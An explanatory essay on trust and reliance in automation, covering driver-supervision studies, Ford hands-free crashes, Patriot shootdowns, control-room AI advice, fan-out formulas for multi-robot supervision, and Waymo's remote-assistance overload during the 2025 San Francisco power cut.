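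Endsley objects that the types of failure overlap. Accidentally switching automation off counts as a human slip, for instance, but a badly designed switch may have caused it. She also sees no evidence that people respond differently to each type, and if they don't, experimenters gain little by distinguishing them. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures (2024)* makes the related argument, using examples from aviation, that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the display shows the crew, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but still leads to trouble.

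One experiment that Cooke describes suggests that the type of failure affects how people handle it. Teams of three took photographs with a simulated drone. In some trials, part of a display stopped showing location information. In others, the third team member, an actor whom the other two believed to be an AI, failed to understand requests. When the display failed, people worked around it by giving each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, they kept repeating the request or gave up on the photograph. Some assumed they were at fault, because they were new to the task and thought the AI should know better.

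The two failures had different causes, and people can respond to a silent display in different ways than to an uncooperative teammate. But an experimenter who tested only the display failure would have concluded that these teams adapt well to failures.

### What the driving experiments leave out

The driving results so far fit the lumberjack effect quite well. Drivers took over about half a second later from Level 3 automation than from Level 2, and when the automation failed silently before a bend, only those who had been sharing control stayed on the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving (2014)*, a review that pooled earlier experiments, reports that situation awareness falls below that of manual driving when drivers turn to other tasks, both with cruise control and with higher automation. It also notes that drivers using cruise control still have to watch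 the road, while those in highly automated cars can attend to something else.

Results for partial automation are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not. Findings on workload were also mixed. How much awareness drivers lose seems to depend partly on what they do with the attention automation frees.

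Driving experiments nevertheless cover only a small part of the range of possible failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated vehicles and sorted the failures in them using Skraaning and Jamieson's classification. In 82 studies, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode of operation, a form of interaction breakdown. Another 22 staged takeovers that an elementary failure might have caused, and only two used a systemic failure.

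Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for this. Researchers may have to guess how a new technology will fail, or lack the money to build more realistic scenarios. Some research questions need only one kind of failure, and some experimenters may reuse a familiar scenario because it is convenient. A crashed car in the lane is easy to program and for other researchers to repeat. It is much harder to simulate a camera that believably misreads a scene while every display looks normal.

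This affects what a plant can learn from driving. The calculation is the same as for the takeover alert, with the type of failure in place of the time budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher degree of automation reduces successful recoveries by 10 percentage points when the car hands control back. In a plant, 30 per cent of failures resemble this and 70 per cent are systemic. Even if drivers and operators responded identically, the overall loss in the plant would be

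$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times s$$

where $s$ is the loss for systemic failures. If $s$ is zero, the plant loses 3 points. If $s$ is 30, it loses 24. If more automation actually helps with some of these failures, as Wickens suspected it might with a stuck valve, the total could even be a gain. Running another hundred driving experiments with a crashed car in the lane would make the figure of 10 more precise but would reveal nothing about $s$.

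The same gap affects military systems. Studies of drivers who mistake one mode for another are relevant to the Patriot officer's error in 2003. But the automation was also acting on a false radar track, and the driving experiments are of very little help in understanding systemic failures like this.

None of the experiments described here gave drivers and plant operators the same degrees of automation and the same types of failure. Such a comparison could start with a sensor that slowly drifts, so that the car's measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead, or the plant's measurement of the level in a tank, gradually becomes less accurate. Each group would work with a warning system, with automation that recommends an action, and with automation that acts by itself. Each person would meet the fault only once, after a long period without trouble, so the experiment would need many participants.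 Recruiting enough drivers is feasible, but recruiting enough licensed operators is difficult. Balfe and colleagues had trouble finding even six signallers because the signal box was short of staff.

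## When operators trust alarms and AI advice too much or too little

A sensor that slowly drifts does little harm if someone checks its readings. A plant operator can compare the tank level with a second gauge, and a driver can judge the gap to the car ahead by eye. Whether they do depends largely on how much they trust the automation.

Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) considers this definition robust and thinks the harder problem is measuring trust in a way practitioners can use.

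Trust affects safety through what people do. After her cruise control has slowed smoothly behind a dozen cars, a driver expects it to slow for the next one, so she looks away from the road at the navigation screen. Her expectation is trust, and looking away is reliance. Either can occur without the other. A driver with a crying child in the back may rely on a system she distrusts, and a plant operator who fully believes a system's advice may still have to verify it because the plant's rules require it.

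Researchers who study alarms also distinguish compliance from reliance. An operator complies when she acts because an alarm has sounded, and relies on the system when she does nothing because no alarm has sounded.

Misuse means depending on automation more than its performance justifies, and disuse means failing to use it where it would help. Misuse can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows bad advice despite contradictory information. Some drivers, for example, have followed their navigation devices into rivers. Misuse can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no advice. A plant operator might overlook falling pressure because no alarm sounded. In 2017, Lin and colleagues reviewed 158 errors of both kinds with navigation devices, 28 per cent of which involved a death. That figure leaves out journeys that went well, so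 it does not measure how dangerous the devices are.

### How far to believe an alarm

How much trust an alarm deserves depends on how common danger is, as well as on how good the detector is. Take a detector that catches 99 per cent of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

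$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $h$ is the hit rate (0.99), $f$ is the false-alarm rate (0.01) and $b$ is the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases in two settings.

| | 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous | 1 case in 10 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 99 | 9,900 |
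| False alarms | 999 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 9% | about 92% |
| Dangerous cases without an alarm | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of danger when the detector is silent | about 1 in 99,000 | about 1 in 900 |

The detector is the same in both columns. An operator has good reason to doubt an alarm when danger is rare, but can relax while the detector is silent; when danger is common, she should believe the alarm and be more careful during silence. So it is poor advice in either setting simply to tell operators to trust the system or not to trust it.

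An alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven may still deserve a response. If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is true, acting on it pays when

$$p \times \text{cost of a missed danger} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of a needless response}$$

If only 9 per cent of alarms are real, responding to one is justified when missing a danger would do at least about ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. A driver should therefore comply, because touching the brakes for nothing does very little harm. The same alarm would be a weak reason for a missile crew to fire, because firing needlessly may kill a friendly pilot.

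Plant operators often have a third option, checking the alarm. If each check takes two minutes, checking all 1,098 alarms in the left-hand column takes about 37 hours, or 22 minutes for every real danger found. An operator who stops checking and assumes the alarms are false saves a lot of time and is usually right, but she will eventually miss one of the 99 real dangers.

Checking an alarm works well if the check uses separate evidence. Suppose a second detector, just as accurate as the first, examines the 1,098 alarms. It confirms about 98 of the 99 true ones and 10 of the 999 false ones, so 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms are true. This assumes the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If the second detector takes its reading from the same faulty sensor as the first, the share of true alarms stays at 9 per cent.

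### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's automatic mode worked well enough against Scud missiles in 1991 that the Army relied on it. In 2003, friendly aircraft were also flying over the batteries. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a low rate of misidentification produces more false targets than real ones. With the invented detector, a battery that tracked 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles would get about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones. Patriot's real error rates were surely different, but crews could not judge from its success against missiles how far to trust its identification of aircraft.

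Crews' excessive trust in a machine only partly explains the shootdowns. In the F-18 case, the officer who ordered his launchers to ready was mistaken about the mode. The automatic mode fires unless someone stops it, so nobody had to accept a recommendation. A crew in that position can only make an error of omission, and whoever chose the mode had already largely decided to rely on the machine.

To stop a false engagement, a crew also needs evidence that the computer lacks. If they see a false track on a screen fed by the same radar, their agreement with the computer does little to confirm that the track is real. Information from air controllers about where friendly aircraft are flying would be a much better check. The Army board's complaint about poorly trained crews therefore seems incomplete, since training helps a crew question a track but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

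After the second shootdown, the Air Force banned the batteries from firing without permission, which moved them from misuse of the automation towards disuse. This did no harm, because no more ballistic missiles came. Organisations will probably tend to overcorrect in this way, because everyone sees when a friendly aircraft is shot down, while the harm from disuse stays hidden until an attack gets through.

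### Drivers who watched and did not react

The best-known driving evidence on misplaced trust comes from Volvo. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each spent half an hour on a rural test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h while the automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved, revealing a full garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about 3 seconds ahead.

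The 30 drivers in the first experiment were told that they would ride in a self-driving car and should supervise it, but got no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at least once, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began to steer before the car braked by itself. The car stopped in time, so the drivers who did nothing because they trusted it were right about the car, even though they had neglected to supervise it.

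In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. In one, 16 drivers first read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise, and got warnings if they looked away too long. Five of them hit the bag. In the other, 60 drivers had classroom training about a week beforehand that told them explicitly that the car would not respond to certain obstacles, and 16 of them crashed. Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) ran into an object they were looking at. One who hit the bag said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag".

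In the group of 16, none of the five drivers who crashed had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, while all who avoided the bag had grabbed the wheel. That suggested drivers should keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers tested this by requiring half of the 60 drivers to do so, but it made no clear difference to how many crashed.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used videos of the same 76 drivers to time each driver's first look of surprise, steering and braking. Drivers with their hands on the wheel responded no earlier than the others, but those who trusted the car to handle the obstacle responded later or not at all. Nobody with low trust crashed. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

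These findings call for caution. The drivers rated their trust after the obstacle, so some who had crashed may have reported high trust to explain their behaviour. The test took place on a track with a safety driver in the back seat. A few drivers remarked that it was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two said they had decided not to intervene. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. Comparing 30 drivers with 46 could also miss a modest benefit from holding the wheel.

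A 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues supports the claim that trust comes first, because the experimenters varied the automation's reliability. In a takeover scenario, drivers whose automation had always worked braked later than those whose automation had worked half the time.

### Two crashes in hands-free cars

In 2024, three people died in two crashes that resembled Volvo's test. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes both. In each crash, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving at night in Ford's hands-free Level 2 mode when the car in front swerved around stationary vehicles in the lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before it hit them.

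In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h. A camera on the steering column recorded where the driver looked in the last 5 seconds. He looked at the central screen for 4 of them, probably at the navigation, and at the road for the other second, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. The camera system was supposed to catch this, but it gave a warning only after the driver had looked away continuously for 5 seconds. Every short glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could look away for four fifths of a journey without getting a warning.

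In Philadelphia, the driver was travelling at about 117 km/h in a work zone with a limit of 72 km/h. The camera system recorded her as looking ahead for the last 5 seconds, but a single picture shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position with a phone, the system recorded every look at the phone as a look through the windscreen.

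The NTSB concluded that both drivers, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, relied too much on the automation. It inferred this in San Antonio from the driver's actions, but nobody measured his trust, and people also fiddle with navigation screens in ordinary cars. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and perhaps further by cannabis, so she would have been slower to react in any car. Several on-road studies cited by the NTSB, including work by Reagan and colleagues in 2021 and 2025, offer broader support for its conclusion. They found that drivers handle phones and screens more when a Level 2 system is on.

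No one knows how often such crashes happen. Ford learned of one of the two crashes from an internet message board and of the other from the NTSB, which considers the federal crash database incomplete for this reason.

The low base rate of stopped cars on motorways explains why the Fords failed to brake. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control deliberately ignores stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and motorways have many more of these than stopped cars. A system that braked for all of them would usually be braking for no reason, and the traffic behind might run into the car. The separate emergency braking system has no such speed cut-off, but it needs a high level of certainty before it brakes. Ford told investigators that it would not expect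 the current generation of these systems to react in conditions like those of the two crashes.

Ford's choice reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system's silence less informative. If a detector never reacts to a certain danger, that danger is as likely when the detector is silent as it would be without the detector. A driver who had for months watched her car slow for moving traffic could not have learned this from experience. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention the cut-off at 65 mph, and hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph.

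Too many false alarms can also lead people to stop using a system. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla driver whose car suddenly braked from 80 mph to about 40 on an Interstate in perfect weather, which drivers call phantom braking. The driver did not use the system for about a month afterward. That is disuse if the automation would otherwise have helped, though the driver's caution seems reasonable after such a fright.

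Drivers may also be unable to correct a false alarm once the car has acted on it. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 25 of 32 people failed to override needless emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. Half of the participants had read a description of the system written like those in real vehicle manuals.

### AI advice in a control room

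Plant and power grid operators often have time to check a recommendation before acting on it. If software suggests switching off a power line to relieve an overload, an operator can simulate the result first. This helps most when the simulation uses measurements that the software did not. The operator also has to think the check is worth the effort, and has less reason to think so as the software keeps giving good advice.

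Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and that an operator gets five in each of 200 shifts a year. The chance that she sees no wrong one all year is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of such operators would go a whole year without seeing the software make an error, which could suggest that it is always right. As a rough rule, after $n$ cases without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below $3/n$. So 300 good recommendations in a row rule out an error rate above about 1 in 100, which is still far too high for a safety-critical task. This limit applies to future cases only if they resemble the past ones, so the count has to restart after an update or when an enemy begins to interfere.

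People who check less make more mistakes. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants used a decision aid to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Those who made more errors of commission, in which they followed wrong advice from the aid, had also been less likely to check the raw sensor data. Less able participants may have both checked less and judged worse, so forcing everyone to check might help less than this result suggests.

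Experienced operators can show much better judgement when they know where the software is weak. The London signallers kept automatic route-setting away from the closed platform because they knew it was weak there, but they didn't reject the whole system. The air traffic controllers with an unreliable conflict detector couldn't tell where it would fail, because it could miss a conflict anywhere.

Advice from newer AI systems may be harder to judge than an alarm because it comes with reasons, and a fluent explanation can persuade an operator even if the recommendation is wrong. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, reports that two academics at the Wharton business school have named this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's judgement as their own. The piece also mentions students who followed a robot away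 from the fire exit in a simulated emergency. Neither example involves trained operators who will answer for the outcome. Such operators may be more sceptical, but they may also be busier.

Chiou argues that the established idea of trust fits people who watch for signals and decide whether to respond. She expects it to explain less about systems that act more independently. With those systems, it also matters how the person's and the system's decisions depend on each other and whether both work toward the same goals. One scorecard for assessing such systems applies nine standards for intelligence analysts to AI. Its scores agree surprisingly well with established measures of trust, but this gives operators limited reassurance, because people can come to trust a system more without it being right more often.

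### Attention monitoring, training and transparency

Designers have tried to correct misplaced trust by monitoring operators, teaching them about failures, and showing them more of what the automation is doing. Driving experiments give some idea of how much the monitoring and teaching help.

| Remedy | Where tested | Result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to look at the road | Victor and colleagues, test track | No glance away over 8 seconds among 16 drivers, against 11 of 30 drivers without reminders; 5 of the 16 still crashed | Interrupts the driver, who may ignore it |
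| Reminders to hold the wheel | Pipkorn and colleagues, test track | No earlier response | Takes away the comfort of hands-free driving |
| Classroom training on limits | Victor and colleagues, test track | 16 of 60 drivers still crashed | A separate session before driving |
| Training to recognise predictable failures | DeGuzman (2019), 16 drivers | Earlier takeover at predictable failures than at unpredictable ones | Every driver had the training, so its effect is unknown |

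Reminders clearly changed where Volvo's drivers looked, but the drivers who got them had also read stricter instructions, which may explain part of the improvement. A person in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and decided when to trigger each reminder. A production car has to do this automatically with a camera, and will make more mistakes. Some Tesla drivers in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of getting messages to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already on it. Drivers who get enough of these messages may stop taking them seriously.

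Some of Ford's problems have simple solutions. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gives top ratings only to cars that warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and the count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 4 seconds out of every 5, so a system that met this standard would have warned him after 12.5 seconds. The NTSB wants the United States to require something similar, and EU rules require distraction warnings in all new vehicles from July 2026. But the San Antonio driver received two warnings in the 30 seconds before the crash, one of them 8 seconds before it, and he went back to looking at the screen. Even a perfect camera would have detected nothing wrong with Volvo's drivers in their last seconds, because they were looking at the obstacle.

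*Adaptive automation* describes two opposite ways a car can respond to a distracted driver, beyond warning her. In one, the driver steers and the automation steps in only when she looks away. This depends less on her trust in the automation, since she doesn't have to monitor it while she drives, but she may look away more if she learns that it will step in. In the other, the automation steers and forces her to take over when she stops paying attention. This is meant to discourage misuse, but it gives control to a driver who has just been inattentive.

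Cameras in a control room could show that an operator has looked at the right display, but not whether she believed it or compared it with anything else. A better measure of reliance is whether she opened the underlying data before accepting a recommendation, which the plant's software can record. Requiring her to open the data every time would add to her workload, and she might soon click through without reading.

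Experiencing a failure does not necessarily correct misplaced trust either. Halfway through the drive in Volvo's group of 16, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six drivers did nothing. After 8 to 18 seconds the car steered back by itself, which may have taught them that it corrects its own mistakes. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. An exercise meant to make people more sceptical should therefore let the failure run its course, so that they see what happens when nobody acts. In a simulator this takes only time, and it is easier to arrange for plant operators and missile crews than for drivers.

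The drivers in DeGuzman's study had learned to anticipate some failures. When one of these was coming, they changed how they watched the road and put their hands on the wheel sooner. This suggests that training helps most where failures have visible causes, such as a sharp bend or worn lane markings. Training is less promising for machine-learning systems, whose failures may have no cause that a person can see.

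Transparency, the remaining remedy, means showing what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The Ford's instrument panel had separate icons for hands-free and hands-required driving. It could also have shown that the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car at the current speed, since this is a fixed rule that the car can display without detecting anything. Volvo's drivers had been told about such limits a week earlier, and many still expected the car to act, so a message at the relevant moment might work better. But a driver who reads it for one second at 120 km/h travels 33 metres without looking at the road.

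A more ambitious display would show the driver what the car has detected. If a stopped car on the road is missing from the screen, she knows that she has to act. But to notice this she must compare the screen with the road, and in that time she could have braked. The comparison makes more sense in a plant, where the operator has minutes to check the software's diagnosis against the readings it used. A missile crew may have time to see that a classification rests on a single radar and ask for a second source if the target is an aircraft, but probably not if it is a ballistic missile.

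A display also repeats the automation's mistakes. If a sensor has drifted, the screen will show a wrong level with a consistent explanation for it, which may make operators trust the wrong level more. Showing which sensors a conclusion depends on would at least help them see where to look for separate evidence.

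## One person supervising many machines

An operator with several machines looks at each one only some of the time, which limits how much a display can help. Armies want one soldier to direct a group of drones, and taxi companies already have small teams in offices helping thousands of driverless cars. Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise effectively the fan-out, and estimate it from how long a machine does well unattended and how long each intervention takes.

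### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time, $NT$, is how long it keeps performing acceptably after the user turns to something else. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long she needs to get it going again. The robot therefore takes up this share of her time:

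$$\frac{IT}{IT + NT}$$

The fan-out, $FO$, is the number of such shares that fit into all of her time:

$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot can work unattended for 120 seconds before its performance becomes unacceptable (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time), it takes up 15 of every 135 seconds, or one ninth of her time. She can therefore supervise nine such robots, a fan-out of 9. After helping the first robot, she has 120 seconds to help the other eight, and she gets back to the first just as its performance becomes unacceptable.

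*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot works effectively after a command by the interaction time. If the robot stands still while the user helps it, this gives 120/15, or 8, the number of robots working at any moment while she helps the ninth. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, but it has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months is at the other extreme.

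Nine robots is an upper limit, because the operator in this example never pauses and always reaches each robot exactly when it needs help. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help next, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their problems differ. If these delays add 10 seconds to each visit, the fan-out drops from 9 to 120/25 + 1, or 5.8.

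Neglect time also tends to be shorter in practice than in tests. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run by itself, but this measure consistently overestimated how long people left it alone. People redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it shorter journeys because they did not trust it to get round an obstacle. An operator who steps in after 60 seconds instead of 120 can handle only five robots.

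A designer can also raise the fan-out without getting more work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to finish the job.

### When requests arrive together

Suppose that 30 driverless vehicles share one remote operator and that each needs one minute of help an hour. These numbers are invented. The operator is busy for 30 minutes of every hour, which sounds comfortable, but two vehicles may need her in the same minute. If requests arrive at random from a large fleet and each takes a time $s$ to deal with, the average wait before she starts on one is

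$$W = \frac{s\,\rho}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of her time that she is busy. With one-minute requests, the average wait is 30 seconds if she is busy half the time, 2 minutes at 80 per cent and 9.5 minutes at 95 per cent. The operator with nine robots is busy 100 per cent of the time, and at that point the formula gives no finite wait at all.

If a storm makes every vehicle need help four times as often, the fleet creates 120 minutes of work an hour for a supervisor who can do 60. Two requests arrive each minute and she deals with one, so the queue grows by one vehicle a minute.

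How far the queue grows depends on what the vehicles do while they wait. If they stop, they send no new requests. Each moving vehicle needs help four times an hour, so when only 15 are moving, they send 60 requests an hour, the most she can handle. The other 15 stand in the street for about 15 minutes at a time. But if the machines cannot stop, and keep running into new problems while they wait, the queue grows by 60 requests an hour for as long as the storm lasts. After one hour, she would need two hours of normal demand to clear the backlog.

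A larger team solves this problem only when requests for help bunch up by chance. With 70 operators who are each busy half the time, random bunching evens out and a vehicle almost never has to wait. But if a storm hits the whole fleet and every vehicle needs help four times as often, the 70 operators have twice as much work as they can do.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, estimates from measurements on a single robot that looking after ten would take between 9 and 31 per cent of one person's time, depending on the task. It adds that such averages put no limit on the number of simultaneous alerts or on waiting times.

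### Experiments with several robots

In an early experiment that Olsen and Goodrich describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. With more autonomous controls, they completed many more sums and drove marginally better, though there were very few participants. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, built on the same idea, that an operator can use the time one robot leaves free to manage others.

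Measured fan-outs vary widely. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not, so one robot took up 43 per cent of a person's time with planning and 60 per cent without it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users, who assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task, reached a plateau at about 8 robots, beyond which extra robots brought diminishing returns. The paper's own study of large simulated swarms of very simple robots found some tasks with no plateau.

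Performance can fall well before the plateau. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots that push objects around in a cluttered space. The person guided them through 20 scenes one at a time, then through the same scenes in groups of four, and the researchers repeated the comparison once. Working in groups cut the longest possible session for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25. But the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person, planning took slightly longer, and the robots succeeded less often. Whether four robots are too many therefore depends on how serious a failure would be.

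Military researchers have tried to get past these limits by having the operator command groups of robots instead of individual ones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a swarm system, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots. If every robot works independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. If she can give one command to a whole group and let software divide the work, she spends less time interacting with each robot and the fan-out rises. This works as long as the robots need the same command. If six of them get stuck in different places, she has to help them one by one.

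*FleetScape* (2026) tests a mixed-reality table for supervising a fleet of inspection drones. In three pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds. The rest were route changes, which took about 51 seconds, and manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS, which took about 38 seconds. These figures imply a fan-out of between 9 and 12, depending on the mix of route changes and manual control. The researchers used the fan-out formula to choose fleet sizes for their main study, so this range is a prediction of how many drones one person could manage.

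All of these estimates assume that the operator knows when she has to intervene. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered an underground robot competition, where the rules allowed one human supervisor. The team designed its robots to need hardly any human input. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong location or type for an object. The robots could not request help with mistakes they had not detected. The team later gave the supervisor a joystick and the ability to set goals by hand. If operators have to look for such errors as well as answer requests, they can supervise fewer machines than the formula suggests.

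### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

Several air forces are developing uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take orders from its pilot. Experiments with operators at a desk will overestimate how many of these aircraft a pilot can direct, because she also has her own to fly. If flying and fighting take 70 per cent of her attention, and each uncrewed aircraft needs one ninth of an operator's full attention, the remaining 30 per cent is enough for 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 aircraft, or two in practice. The 70 per cent is an assumption, and the share would change during a mission. When an enemy fires at the formation, the pilot has to defend herself just when the uncrewed aircraft are most likely to need new orders. A sensible estimate would use her spare attention in the busiest minute of the mission, which may be close to zero.

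### Control rooms

A plant operator may be responsible for hundreds of control loops, which seems like far more than a drone operator could handle. The fan-out formula fits this work poorly because it treats machines as independent, and the loops in a plant share pipes, pumps and power supplies. If a loop needs two minutes of attention once in a 12-hour shift, the formula gives a fan-out of 720/2 + 1 = 361. But one failed pump can disturb dozens of loops and set off an alarm flood. The operator then has one hard problem to diagnose, and working through the loops in order would not solve it. Extra staff help less than they would with a queue of separate requests, because three people cannot diagnose a fault three times as fast.

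Workload on a quiet day is a poor basis for deciding how many people a control room needs. The London signallers had the least work when they used the most automated system, but their workload also rose most steeply with that system when the platform closed. They worked only their usual area, so the experiment cannot show how much more track each could have taken on.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

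When a driverless taxi's software cannot determine what to do, the car sends a request to an agent in an office, because nobody on board can take over. The agent looks through the car's cameras and answers a question, confirms a plan or suggests a path round an obstacle. The software can then accept or reject the advice. Because the agent does not steer, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds matters much less than it would for a drone pilot.

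In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate driverless vehicles how they organise this work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck that gets no answer performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Amazon's Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and will take taxis out of service if necessary. Tesla's agents can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, agents wait in a common pool, and most exchanges last only seconds. Waymo also wrote that, as a precaution, its cars request help even in some situations they could handle confidently, and that the cars usually resolve the question before an agent answers.

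Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Parked cars rarely need help, so the number of moving cars per agent is a better measure of workload. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If the cars average 15 mph, which is a guess, each agent covers about 23 moving cars. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* puts the fleet at over 3,800 by September 2026. Waymo needs far more than 70 agents to cover every shift, so the article is wrong to report 70 as the total it employs.

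*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people assist their vehicles, so it is unclear how busy the agents are. Waymo has given a rough interaction time but not the neglect time, which the fan-out formula also requires. The companies call these figures commercially sensitive, which may be true, but without them a city cannot judge how much spare capacity an operator has. Motional, another of the seven, did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6 per cent. This suggests that its software has improved, though the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

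The companies also said that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a case in which an agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The case shows that a car can act on an agent's mistake, but a single case can't show how often the software fails to catch bad advice. Agents will probably make more mistakes when they are rushing through a queue.

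### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company added these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

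In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

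The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of them. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

SFCTA also reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stops delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge that stopped the cars also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to get a car moved. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

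Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since the cars coped for about five hours and the trouble began when the agents could not keep up. But the software's rule for requesting confirmation created the extra work, so the management and software causes are hard to separate. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot reach an agent no matter how many are on duty. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not say how many cars lost their connection.

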